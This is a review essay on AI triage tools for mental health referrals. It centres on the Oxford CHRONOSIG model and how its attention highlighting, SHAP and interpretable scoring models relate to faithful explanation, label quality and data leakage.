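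Newer products may be steadier. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases in 16 versions each. Race and sex had no significant effect, although the data could not rule out differences large enough to matter. But in borderline cases, where doctors had accepted either of two levels of urgency, a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Nearly all of these stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable. Such a remark may also be relevant, since a triage nurse would probably want to hear what Leah's mother thinks.

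None of these audits needed explanations from the models. The researchers changed the input and compared the outputs, much as Leah's nurse might remove the sentence about the neighbours and run the letter again. But Ramaswamy and colleagues also found written reasons useful. Most of the emergencies that ChatGPT Health underrated were versions of an asthma attack. Its explanation included a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A doctor who read this would have known at once that something was wrong, whether or not the text described what had actually produced the answer.

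### The case for relying on validation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine often uses treatments without knowing why they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain. Lithium is a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, but how it works is still uncertain. Patients have also suffered from treatments based on convincing theories that turned out to be false. London concluded that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, showing that something works reliably can matter more than explaining how. If a service rejects the more accurate of two tools because it is opaque, more patients will get the wrong recommendation.

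Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) added in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that explanations of single decisions often fail to explain. A heat map can highlight part of a chest x-ray without showing what about it mattered. Doctors then tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have looked for. The same could happen with Leah. If the tool highlights the sentence about her neighbours, the nurse will probably assume that it has detected a possible delusion. But the highlighting would reassure the nurse just as much if the tool had responded to the word "certain", which GPs happened to use in many letters about patients whom the early intervention team accepted.

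Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thorough validation in different populations as a more direct way to make tools safe. They still saw a use for explanations in the hands of developers looking for faults across a whole model, which is close to what happened with the asthma rule. (Ghassemi is also an author of both *The Medium is the Message* and *Sense and Sensitivity*, which are examples of the testing this approach requires.)

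This is a strong case, but it depends on someone validating the tool. *AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health* (Kandeel, Abo Hamza and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of AI in mental health published up to 2024, and only seven had audited for fairness or bias. An overall accuracy figure can also hide which patients the errors affect. If 3% of referrals concern women who have recently given birth, a tool could misroute every one of them and still be 97% accurate. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a comparison of newer models on respiratory questions, Grok 4.1 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 13.3% of its answers overall and in 22% of its answers to high-risk cases.

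The way a test collects its answers can also change the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health underrated 51.6% of emergencies, based on four written cases in 16 versions each. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave one version of each of those cases to six other models. The models underrated 17% of the emergencies under the original instructions, which made them choose one of four letters. They underrated 50% when they answered patient-style messages in free text, although every answer counted as an error there advised care the same day. In a separate experiment on an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers and in none of the 25 where it had to pick a letter. A hospital that chooses a tool on its validation results therefore needs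 to know whether the test resembled how its staff will use the tool.

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also distrusts explanations added afterwards, but draws a different conclusion. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that a simple explanation of a complex model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to the model. If an explanation is right for 90% of patients, a doctor still does not know whether to believe it for the patient in front of her. Rudin recommends building models that people can read in the first place. When the data consist of meaningful features, she argued, such models are usually as accurate as complex ones, or nearly so.

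The results from Caruana and colleagues fit her claim. On the pneumonia data, their readable model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest, a common opaque method. On readmission data for nearly 300,000 patients, with almost 4,000 features each, it was about as accurate as the best opaque model they tried.

A readable model needs meaningful features, but a referral letter is written in prose. Before such a model could score Leah's letter, something would have to extract facts from it, such as "seven months since birth" and "possible delusion". A language model could do that, and a simple formula could then score the teams. This follows the TIFU group's advice to confine the opaque stage to producing the features. The design is attractive for triage because the nurse could check each extracted fact against the letter. But the designers must choose the features in advance, so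 the scores would not reflect anything they had not thought of.

It is unclear how much accuracy that would sacrifice. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models performed better than conventional machine learning when emergency triage data were incomplete or unlike the training data. This was not a direct test of Rudin's claim, because conventional methods include opaque ones, but it suggests that giving up language models altogether would reduce accuracy in such cases.

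People who use a readable model also need to be able to tell whether a pattern in it is real or an error. In their model, Caruana and colleagues saw pneumonia risk jump at age 67 and again at 86. They could only guess whether the cause was retirement, a change in how doctors treated the very old, or a quirk of the model.

### Why routing is harder to validate

London's comparison with aspirin works because doctors could see that the pain went away. But a triage model's accuracy usually means how often it picks the team that accepted the patient. If 40 of 1,000 previously referred patients would have done better with a different team, a tool that copied every past decision would still be 100% accurate. A tool that sent those 40 patients to the better team and matched the past decisions on the rest would score 96%, so a buyer who compared the two figures would choose the worse tool.

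Following what happens to patients would help only partly. If Leah goes to the early intervention team, her record will eventually show how she did there, but not how she would have done with the perinatal team. The service cannot simply compare her with women the perinatal team treated, because someone had reasons for sending them there, just as doctors had reasons for sending asthmatic patients to intensive care.

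Mistakes in routing are also less visible than deaths from pneumonia. If a team rejects a referral and the dataset records only the team that finally accepted the patient, the dataset shows the delay but not the mistake. The delay is ambiguous because patients also wait when the right team is full.

Finally, the right team depends partly on local convention, since areas differ in which teams they have and whom those teams accept. If a tool trained in Oxford did badly in Derbyshire, it might have assessed the patients wrongly or learned how Oxford divides patients between its teams. External validation would produce the same low score in both cases. To find out which had happened, someone would have to go through the disputed referrals and check what the recommendations were based on.

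A trial could avoid some of these problems. A service could randomly assign referrals to be triaged with or without the tool, then compare how long patients waited to be seen by a team that kept them, how often teams passed them on, and how many reached a crisis. Where either of two teams could reasonably take a patient, choosing between them at random might also be acceptable, though it would not have been for intensive care. Good results would be the kind of evidence London asks for and would justify using a tool that nobody fully understood. But a trial would need very many referrals to detect harm to a small group, such as women with psychosis after childbirth, and its results could go out of date when a team changed its remit.

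Without such a trial, a high accuracy figure is weak evidence that a routing tool is safe, and the tool's reasons can supply some of the missing evidence. Zhou and Geng warn that models trained on health records may rely on earlier service use or a clinician's existing concern, and so predict documentation rather than illness. A tool might send Leah back to the eating disorders team merely because it once treated her. If past patients often returned to their old teams, relying on earlier treatment would make the tool more accurate, but the nurse could spot the problem by seeing which notes the tool had used. Those reasons would not show her a bias in the labels. If teams used to turn away one group of patients more readily than others, the tool could give ordinary clinical reasons for each patient in that group, and the service would notice the bias only by comparing recommendations across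 groups.

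## How the Oxford triage model picks a team and shows its evidence

Taylor and colleagues built a model that reads a patient's notes, recommends one of five mental health teams and highlights the words that most influenced its choice. On past referrals, it picked the right team 98.1% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because it depends on which referrals the researchers included and perhaps on notes that a triage nurse would not have had. Taylor's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Large Language Models for the NHS and Psychiatry* (2024), describes the same model in more detail but contradicts the paper on this point.

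### Deciding which team had accepted a patient

The records came from Oxford Health NHS Foundation Trust, which provides specialist mental health care to the 1.2 million people of Oxfordshire and Buckinghamshire. The researchers had about 8 million notes on some 200,000 patients, covering more than ten years, with identifying details removed.

To train the model on these records, the researchers had to label each referral as accepted or rejected. The trust's system had a field for this, but staff filled it in unreliably, and some recorded a rejection only by entering a discharge date. So the researchers worked with Oxford clinicians to write a rule that counted a referral as accepted if it was still open 14 days after it arrived, and as rejected if someone had closed it by then. They dropped any referral that was less than 14 days old when they extracted the data, because its outcome was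 still unknown.

Suppose Leah's letter goes to the early intervention team, which closes the referral after four days and forwards it. The CMHT and the perinatal team each do the same within a week, and the eating disorders team then accepts her. The rule counts this as four separate referrals, three rejected and one accepted.

The rule will get some cases wrong. It counts a patient as accepted if the team takes three weeks to turn her away, and as rejected if the team sees her once and discharges her after ten days. Taylor and colleagues plotted how long referrals stayed open and found that many closed on the day they arrived, with a slight second peak at around 14 days. Moving the cut-off by a few days would change the labels of the referrals in that second peak. Nobody had experts label a sample of referrals to check how often the rule was right.

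The model chose between the eating disorders, early intervention, perinatal, older adults' and intellectual disability teams. The researchers left out crisis teams, which work to different criteria, and general community mental health teams (CMHTs), which in Oxford both treat patients and pass referrals on to other teams. When they tried including CMHTs, the model appeared to assign CMHTs to patients whom the specialist teams had accepted. The final data had 17,629 referrals for training and 4,272 for evaluation, with no patient in both sets.

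### Why the model never learned to reject

Teams had accepted all of these referrals, so three of Leah's four would not have been included. Taylor and colleagues excluded rejected referrals for two reasons. First, a model that could answer "reject" might learn to do so by default. If teams turned away 600 of every 1,000 referrals, a model that rejected everybody would be right 60% of the time without learning anything about the patients, and it would repeat the habits that people already criticise in triage. Second, they wanted clinicians to be able to ask why a patient suits a particular team, and the records seldom explain a rejection. The patient may have lived outside the team's area or needed a crisis team, or the team may have had reasons it never wrote down.

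The first reason is the stronger one. A model could give each team a separate yes or no and still highlight the evidence for each. Taylor and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, with one specialised model per team, but point out that this would bring back the original problem because each model would learn its team's biases about whom to reject. Leaving out the rejections does not remove those biases, though. If the perinatal team used to turn away a certain group of women, few of them would appear among its accepted patients, and the model would have little chance to learn that such women belong there.

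The drawback is that the tool always recommends a team, even if Leah needs only her GP. Taylor acknowledges that it would also make a recommendation, probably a wrong one, for a patient unlike anyone in the training data, and would still show a probability and highlighted text. The tool also does little to stop patients being bounced between teams. If the recommended team turns Leah down, the next team to run the tool on the same notes will get the same recommendation.

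The missing CMHT option matters most for the teams competing for Leah. Besides the 47% of early intervention's referrals that went on to a general CMHT within 30 days, 36% of the perinatal team's did, against about 1% of the older adults' team's, according to a table in Taylor's thesis. (The same table casts doubt on the 43% that, in the paper, went from early intervention to a crisis team. It has no column for crisis teams and places the 43% under early intervention itself, which suggests that these patients stayed where they were.)

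The 98.1% therefore measures only how well the model identifies which of the five teams will accept a patient, given that one of them will. A nurse at a single point of access does not yet know whether any of these teams will accept the patient.

### Three ways to read a long record

The researchers started from RoBERTa, a general language model with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained it further on Oxford notes so it would learn how the trust's staff write. *Developing Healthcare Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Taylor, Schofield and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of doing this and found that every model adapted to healthcare text did better than its general starting point.

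RoBERTa can process only 512 tokens at once, and half of the referrals had more than 1,323 tokens of notes. Taylor and colleagues tried three ways round this:

- **Voting by note.** The model reads up to 512 tokens of each note and picks a team for it, and the team with the most votes wins. A line about a missed phone call counts as much as a full assessment, so a dozen short notes from Leah's time with the eating disorder service would outvote her GP's letter.
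- **Cutting the record short.** The researchers joined all the notes together, newest first, and the model read as much as it could. They tried this with RoBERTa and with Clinical Longformer, a model that can process 4,096 tokens but had not learned from Oxford notes.
- **Segment-and-batch.** They joined the notes in the same way, cut the text into segments of up to 512 tokens, and ran each segment through RoBERTa separately. They then put the results back in order, and a further step, label-aware attention, combined them. This is the method with the limit of about 12,000 tokens.

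The table gives the paper's results, along with the average share of each record that the method discarded, which Taylor calculated for the thesis.

| Method | Text discarded | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting by note | 1.8% | 0.935 | 0.846 |
| First 512 tokens | 50.5% | 0.974 | 0.922 |
| First 4,096 tokens | 12.7% | 0.975 | 0.924 |
| Segment-and-batch | 5.2% | 0.981 | 0.938 |

The model that read only the newest 512 tokens, discarding half of the average record, was just 0.7 percentage points less accurate than the best one, so those tokens were usually enough to identify the team. Adapting RoBERTa to Oxford notes greatly improved this model, whose F1 was only 0.772 without the adaptation. Segment-and-batch scored 0.922 even with the general RoBERTa. The researchers also tested a form of training that needs less compute and adjusts only 0.8 million parameters. It lowered segment-and-batch's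 F1 by just 0.014.

### What F1 adds to accuracy

F1 combines precision and recall for each team. Precision is the share of the model's recommendations to a team that were for patients the team had accepted. Recall is the share of the team's accepted patients whom the model recommended to it.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the perinatal team accepted 50 patients. The model recommends that team for 40 patients and is right about 30 of them. Its precision is 0.75 (30/40), its recall is 0.60 (30/50), and its F1 is 0.67.

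Accuracy makes a model look better than it is when one team takes most of the patients, as the older adults' team did in the Oxford data. If that team had accepted 900 of 1,000 referrals and the other four had accepted 25 each, a model that always chose older adults would be 90% accurate. Its F1 would be 0.95 for older adults and zero for every other team, an average of 0.19 across the five. In Taylor and colleagues' results, the average recall (0.933) is lower than the accuracy (0.981), which happens only if each team counts equally in the average. Their F1 of 0.938 therefore gives small teams the same weight as large ones.

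That figure is still an average. The model got about 81 of the 4,272 evaluation referrals wrong, and neither figure shows how many of those belonged to the perinatal team. The model also wasn't compared with a simple rule based on age alone, which might have sorted most of the referrals correctly because services for older adults usually take people over 65. Taylor had no access to patients' age, sex or ethnicity as separate data, so could not test such a rule or check whether the model worked equally well for different groups.

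### How attention becomes highlighting

Label-aware attention gives each team its own way of reading the record. For every token i, the language model produces a list of 768 numbers, hᵢ, that represents the token in its context. The method then does three calculations for each team t:

zᵢ = tanh(P hᵢ)

aₜᵢ = exp(uₜ · zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uₜ · zⱼ)

vₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ hᵢ

The first line transforms each token's numbers using a learned grid of weights, P, and squeezes the results to between −1 and 1. The second line multiplies zᵢ, number by number, by uₜ, a learned list of numbers for team t, and adds up the results to give the token a relevance score for that team. It then turns these scores into attention weights that add up to one across the whole record. The third line uses those weights to combine all the tokens into vₜ, a single summary of the patient for that team, and the classifier uses these summaries.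 The model learned P and every uₜ from the labels alone, without anyone marking which words were important.

Suppose each of three passages in Leah's letter were a single token, with these relevance scores:

| Passage | Early intervention: score | Early intervention: weight | Perinatal: score | Perinatal: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain the neighbours are discussing her | 2.5 | 0.77 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
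| Has barely slept for weeks | 1.0 | 0.17 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Had a baby seven months ago | 0.0 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 0.63 |

If one of the 768 numbers is 4 for the first passage, 1 for the second and −2 for the third, it becomes 0.77 × 4 + 0.17 × 1 + 0.06 × (−2) = 3.13 in the early intervention summary. In the perinatal summary it becomes −0.47. The model therefore summarises the same letter about Leah differently for each team.

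The prototype screen colours the text according to these weights, with darker blue for more weight. A nurse could use it to find the important lines in a long record quickly, which was one of the researchers' main aims. But she could easily read too much into the colour. A weight shows how much of a passage went into the team's summary, but not whether the passage raised or lowered the team's score. If a high value of that one number lowers the score for early intervention, the sentence about the neighbours will have counted against the team while appearing in the darkest blue. The weights also have to add up to one, so some words will get more weight than others even in a letter that contains nothing relevant. And a token's 768 numbers already reflect the words around it, so a word in blue may have got its weight from a nearby word. Experiments are needed to test whether attention weights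 identify what drove a recommendation.

### A map of past patients

The second half of the screen is a map. Each dot is a referral from the training data, and a red cross marks the current patient. The researchers drew it using t-SNE, a technique that reduces the 768 numbers to two and is designed to keep similar cases close together. If Leah's cross is well inside the early intervention cluster, she resembles the patients that team usually accepted. A cross between two clusters gives the nurse a reason to examine the referral more closely.

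This could partly make up for the model's lack of a "none of these" option, because an unusual patient might land well away from every cluster. But t-SNE preserves close neighbours much better than long distances, so the warning would be unreliable: the map may place such a patient at the edge of a cluster they have little in common with. The map also doesn't show what Leah has in common with the patients around her. They might have similar symptoms, or their letters might just follow the same clinic's standard format.

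Taylor and colleagues call this combination "interpretability through presentation". They doubt that anyone can make a language model's inner workings fully intelligible, so they show users pictures of the main stages between input and output. They left testing the display with clinicians to later studies.

### Four invented notes

To demonstrate the screen without exposing real patients, a clinician on the research team wrote four examples.

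The first is a mental state examination, a structured description of how a patient seems on the day. The man says he hears no voices, but during the interview he murmurs to someone who isn't there. He is almost certain people are interfering with his phone. Early intervention is the obvious choice. The example is easier than it looks because the note ends with the examiner's conclusion that the signs are consistent with a psychotic episode, so the model does not have to infer psychosis from the man's behaviour.

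The second summarises a team discussion about a man who hears voices, which have become much worse in the past two months. The model gave most weight to clear signs of schizophrenia, and the expected team is again early intervention. The note also describes recent, serious suicidal behaviour. Many triage nurses would want a crisis team to see him that day, but the model cannot recommend one.

The third combines three short notes, from a clinic appointment, a neuropsychology assessment and a home visit, about a woman whose memory has been failing for nearly two years. The model highlighted much of the text, especially the plans for next steps. In the version in Taylor's thesis, one of those plans is to ask for input from the "older adult community team", so the note itself contains the correct answer.

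The fourth and hardest example describes a patient who used to be under a learning disability team but now needs a falls assessment. It mentions the old team in the first sentence, then discusses grab rails and everyday tasks at home. The clinician who wrote it meant it to suggest frailty and therefore the older adults' team.

If "learning disability" were highlighted darkest, a nurse would have reason to distrust a recommendation to send the patient back. The same highlighting would be puzzling if the model had recommended the older adults' team, because the colour does not show whether the words counted for or against the recommendation. The paper's commentary discusses the highlighting in the second and third notes, but not in this one.

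The intended answer is also debatable. The note doesn't give the patient's age, and it records that there appears to be no cognitive problem that would add to the risk. A younger person with a learning disability can also fall and need rails on the stairs, and in some areas the learning disability team would arrange them. The nurse would need the patient's date of birth and the two teams' remits, and highlighting can't show either unless it is in the text.

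### Whether the notes gave away the answer

The third note shows how a model can pick the right team by finding the team's name in the text. How often this could have happened with real patients depends on where their records ended.

According to the paper, each case consisted of a referral and the notes on the patient's care from then until discharge. If the perinatal team had accepted Leah, her case would include months of that team's notes, with its nurses' names and its clinic's address. The model could use those details to pick the right team. Researchers call this leakage, which means that the training or test data contain information that will not exist when people use the tool. Because the model processed the newest notes first, the version limited to 512 tokens would often have processed little except notes from the end of treatment.

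The original plan for CHRONOSIG, the project behind the model, was to cut off each record at the referral, so that the model would use only the information a triage team has. Taylor's thesis reports that the model used only notes dated on or before the day of referral. But the thesis and the paper give the same number of cases, the same note lengths and the same scores. They almost certainly describe the same experiment, so one of their descriptions of which notes the model used is probably wrong.

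The note lengths support the thesis. Taylor and colleagues found that the median record was about 1,400 tokens long for both accepted and rejected referrals. If records had continued to discharge, those of accepted patients should have been much longer, because they would have included weeks or months of treatment. Rejected referrals closed within 14 days, many of them on the same day. This evidence is indirect, and only a rerun with a strict cut-off would settle the matter.

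Even records that stop on the day of referral can reveal which team accepted the patient. A note from later that day might record the acceptance. The referral itself may also name the team it was sent to, and that team is always the correct answer because the researchers kept only accepted referrals. Referrals that name the team would not be rare, since many Oxford referrers wrote directly to a specialist team.

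For example, suppose that 600 of 1,000 test records name the accepting team, and the model gets all of those right, along with 95% of the other 400. Its overall accuracy is 98%. If none of a nurse's records name the team in advance, its accuracy for her will be 95% at best, and probably lower, because a model that can rely on names can do well without learning as much about symptoms.

Highlighting exposed this kind of shortcut in Oxford. When Taylor examined the explanations of individual decisions, the model had put some of its attention on addresses and clinicians' names. In other cases, the most heavily weighted words were building names that included words such as "memory". Taylor also gives the example of a brain imaging centre in Oxford that older adults often visit for dementia assessments. The model could easily learn to associate the centre with the older adults' team, and its recommendation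 might be correct but would rest on where patients go for scans. Nobody found the faults in the pneumonia and healthcare cost cases by reading explanations of individual patients' scores, but Taylor did find one that way here, at least in a research setting.

This review could not establish how many of the correct answers relied on such clues. A service could find out by blanking every team name, staff name and address in the test records and rerunning the model. If F1 for the perinatal team fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the original score would have depended heavily on names. The service should also remove everything written after the triage decision, using the time of each note as well as its date.

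### CHRONOSIG since 2024

Taylor describes the model as very early work that was not fit for use in a live clinic, and the project has since moved towards other tasks. When the project won its funding, one of the researchers told the University of Oxford's news service that the tool would suggest a treatment pathway and explain its suggestion. Oxford AHSN, an NHS innovation body, later interviewed people who might use the tool. *Evaluating AI-augmented decision support tool to assist referrals into secondary mental healthcare* reports that they particularly valued a summary of the patient's psychiatric history, because reading old notes takes so long, and wanted more evidence that the tool could help send patients to the right team. Dan Joyce, one of the project's leaders, said the findings had led the group to change course and deliver "what clinicians want, rather than what we had expected".

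*AI assisted triage of UK patients in mental health care services* (Smith, Hamer-Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes the five-team model as earlier proof-of-concept work. The 2026 study instead uses the same kind of records to identify people whose depression has not responded to treatment and who get stuck between their GP and specialist care. Turning any of this into a working product would take commercial partners and a cost analysis, according to Oxford Academic Health Partners' *Augmenting clinical decision making with Chronosig*.

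The model's accuracy therefore reflects an older generation of technology. Current language models can process far more than the 50,000 tokens in Oxford's longest records, so a team building the tool today would not need to split those records or drop the oldest notes. Taylor and colleagues ruled out the large models of 2024 partly because of confidentiality and cost, though the cost was already falling. On a separate task using hospital records, Taylor estimated that training and running a 7-billion-parameter model would cost about £112, compared with about £5 for one roughly the size of RoBERTa. Developers elsewhere have moved on to systems that coordinate several AI agents, such as the one Sahu, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe in *OccuTriage* for workplace health referrals in the UK.

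A newer model could also work from written instructions that give each team's remit and include "none of these" and "ask the GP about risk" as possible answers. The service would not first need to collect thousands of labelled rejections. The model could produce a written explanation that quotes the record, although a fluent explanation may leave out what produced the answer. It would not have label-aware attention, because that is a layer the Oxford researchers trained for their five teams.

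Better models would not fix the labels. The 14-day rule would still count slow rejections as acceptances, and past decisions would still reflect which patients each team preferred. Leakage could get worse, because a model that reads the whole record is more likely to come across the accepting team's name.

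## Testing whether the displayed reasons drove the recommendation

Suppose a triage tool recommends early intervention for Leah because a receptionist typed "EI referral" in the heading of the letter, but the tool highlights the sentence about her neighbours. The nurse finds this convincing, because a possible delusion is a good reason to involve that team, yet the score would have been just as high without that sentence. The explanation is plausible, meaning that it makes sense to a clinician, but it is not faithful, because it doesn't show what produced the score.

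An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. If a tool highlights the name of a brain scanning centre, and deleting the name changes the recommendation, the highlighting is faithful even though no clinician would choose a team on that basis. This explanation is more useful than the one Leah's nurse got, because it shows staff that the recommendation rests on a bad reason.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced *ERASER*, a collection of datasets and measures for testing the reasons models give. They pointed out that if a model's reasons match the passages people marked as relevant, that shows only that the reasons are plausible. To find out whether a passage affected a prediction, someone has to change the text and run the model again. How much a tool needs that test depends on how it produces its reasons.

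### The dispute over attention

The Oxford model's colouring follows its attention weights and can show readers where to look first in a long record. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether this kind of colouring can also show why a model recommended a particular team.

Jain and Wallace (2019, *Attention is not Explanation*) trained attention-based models on texts including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They ranked the words in each text by attention weight, and again by how much deleting each word changed the prediction. If attention showed which words drove the prediction, the two rankings should have agreed. Agreement averaged about 0.4 for the discharge summaries and about 0.3 for the film reviews, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

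They also changed the weights while leaving the rest of the model alone. In one negative film review, the model had given a lot of weight to the word "waste". The researchers found a very different set of weights that emphasised "was" and produced the same prediction. A reader who saw only the second set would have concluded, implausibly, that the model classified the review as negative largely because of the word "was". In many other texts, even shuffling the weights at random barely changed the prediction.

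Jain and Wallace suspected that the trouble arose because each word's numbers already reflect its neighbours, so weight on "was" may really be weight on "waste" nearby. In simpler models that process each word separately, attention agreed much better with the other measures of importance. Diabetes was an exception among the hospital records. When a model detected it, moving the model's attention to other words did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the notes revealed the diagnosis. Highlighting may therefore be more reliable for a letter that names a condition than for one like Leah's, which only describes what she believes and does.

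Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these altered weights were artificial, because Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text after training and no working model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead tried training a whole model to make the same predictions while attending to different words, which they considered a fairer test. They succeeded, but the weights could not move as far from the originals as Jain and Wallace's had.

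They then gave each set of weights to a simple model that processed every word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this model had an F1 of 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with the alternative ones and 0.40 with equal weights for every word, so the original weights evidently reflected, at least in part, which words were informative. But on a task about types of anaemia, the alternative weights worked just as well as the originals.

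Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one, and that people sometimes want only a plausible account. But they conceded that their results should worry anyone who treats attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. They also proposed an easy check, which is to compare the model with one that uses equal attention weights. On one news task, the equal-weight model scored 0.960 and the model with learned attention scored 0.964. In such a case, they wrote, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The Oxford researchers could retrain their model with equal weights and see whether its F1 stayed near 0.938.

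The debate isn't settled, but few researchers now defend raw attention weights as a complete explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of ways to score the importance of inputs, repeats the criticism that very different weights can give nearly the same prediction. It describes two methods, now standard for current language models, that trace influence through all of a model's layers. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) still uses the weights, but as one part of a larger calculation.

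In the Oxford design, the model processes segments separately, so the numbers representing a word can contain information only from that word's segment. The total weight on a segment is therefore a better guide to where the information came from than the colour of any single word.

A stricter design uses two models. The first picks out a few passages, and the second predicts the team from those passages alone, so no other text can have directly affected its prediction. DeYoung and colleagues describe such explanations as faithful by construction. The nurse would still not know why the first model chose those passages, and it might have chosen them because of something in the text it left out.

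### Sharing out the score with SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it. Unlike attention, it shows whether each input counted for or against a given team.

A patient's letter might mention weight loss, and their record might contain old notes from an eating disorder service. With neither piece of information, the tool gives the eating disorders team a probability of 0.10. With only the weight loss it gives 0.30, with only the old notes 0.20, and with both 0.60. The weight loss adds 0.20 if it is added first and 0.40 if it is added after the old notes, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.30. The old notes add 0.10 if they are added first and 0.30 if they are added second, so their SHAP value is 0.20. Together the two values account for the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.60.

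For n inputs, the formula is:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(B + i) − v(B)]

Here v is the model's output, B is the set of inputs that come before input i, and the sum covers every possible order. A letter with 20 passages has more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

The example also shows how SHAP can mislead. The separate effects of the two inputs would raise the probability only to 0.40. The other 0.20 came from their combination, and SHAP split it equally between them. A nurse who saw 0.30 and 0.20 would not know that the two facts alone added only 0.20 and 0.10. Whoever sets up SHAP also has to choose how to represent a missing passage in the model's input, and different choices can give different values.

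Even an accurate SHAP value may give clinicians no new information. Brown, Marostica and colleagues (2026), in *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, trained a model to predict which patients at three American emergency departments would be admitted. On 183,789 visits from a later year, it had an AUC of 0.870. SHAP ranked the urgency level assigned by a triage nurse as the most important input. The model did rely on that rating, but a nurse who asks why a patient is likely to be admitted learns little from being shown her own rating. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that several inputs may reflect nurses' judgement and each hospital's habits. A routing tool's explanation could likewise repeat a colleague's suggestion, such as a note saying "?psychosis, try EI".

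### Symptoms in place of words

SHAP can score single words, but a clinician gains little from learning that "through" added 0.02. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes explanations based on symptoms, developed with clinicians. The system uses the transcript of a structured interview to estimate whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis. It divides the transcript by 15 kinds of symptom, including suspiciousness, which would cover Leah's belief about her neighbours. A language model summarises each part, a classifier estimates the risk from the summaries, and SHAP scores them.

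The team trained and tested the system on 943 transcripts from 581 people at 24 sites in several countries. It was about 91% accurate, which is less impressive than it sounds because 84% of the transcripts came from people at high risk. Dividing and summarising the transcripts made a bigger difference to recognising healthy people, raising the share that one of the classifiers identified correctly from 40% to 81%.

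Twenty-eight clinicians and trained research assistants then rated seven ways of presenting the reasons, from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable):

| Format | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of single words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with words highlighted | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One written summary | 4.08 |
| Several written summaries | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
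| Symptom chart with a written summary | 4.32 |

The differences among the four highest-rated formats were not statistically significant, so a service could reasonably choose the sentences, which are the easiest of the four to check against a record. Five raters also scored how well each format matched clinical reasoning and again preferred the new formats.

These ratings measure how well people liked and understood the explanations, not whether the explanations were faithful. The design could make them unfaithful in several ways. SHAP scores the words of the language model's summary, so the explanation would not reveal whether the model had omitted or distorted something in the transcript. The system decides by majority vote among the parts of the interview. A part that barely counts as high risk has the same vote as one that clearly does, so a longer bar on the symptom chart need not mean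 more influence on the result. The sentence format shows only the evidence for high risk and leaves out any evidence against it.

A second language model writes the summaries that clinicians see. Fong and colleagues automatically checked these summaries against their source and found that 6.76% of statements, about one in 15, contradicted the source. Clinicians found this summary format among the easiest to understand.

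### Scoring models that show their own arithmetic

If the explanation is the calculation itself, it cannot differ from what the model did. Kelly, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Model With Probabilistic Integrated Scoring for Mental Health Treatment Prediction*, built such a model for a Danish online therapy service. It recommends treatment for depression, panic, social phobia or a specific phobia. The model scores each questionnaire much as a clinician does when adding up the answers by hand, except that it has learned how much each answer should count. It then combines these scores with facts such as earlier diagnoses to produce a probability for each treatment.

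The researchers used data from 1,068 patients and tested the model on 267 of them. Its balanced accuracy (the average recall across the four treatments) was 0.79. Recall was lowest for social phobia, at 0.70, and highest for specific phobias, at 0.88. A recommendation counted as correct if it matched the treatment that the service's psychologists had chosen. The psychologists based their choices partly on interviews and written comments that the model did not have.

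The model can explain any of the four probabilities, so a clinician can see why it favoured one treatment over another, such as panic over depression. For one patient, the panic questionnaire raised the probability of panic treatment and lowered that of depression treatment, while the depression questionnaire contributed most to raising the probability of depression treatment. The model also repeats each prediction many times with a random 5% of its connections switched off. For this patient, the resulting ranges for panic and depression overlapped, which would give a clinician reason to consider both.

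The displayed reasons accurately reflected how each version of the model reached its recommendation, but they could change when the model was retrained. When Kelly and colleagues trained it 30 times, the strongest reason for recommending depression treatment was the depression questionnaire in 21 runs and an earlier diagnosis of depression in the other nine. The two inputs overlap, so training could favour either one, and a routine update could change the main reason shown for the same patient. The training method also pushes the weights of overlapping questions towards zero. The model's anxiety score came almost entirely from two of the questionnaire's seven questions, so a clinician might wrongly conclude that the other five did not matter.

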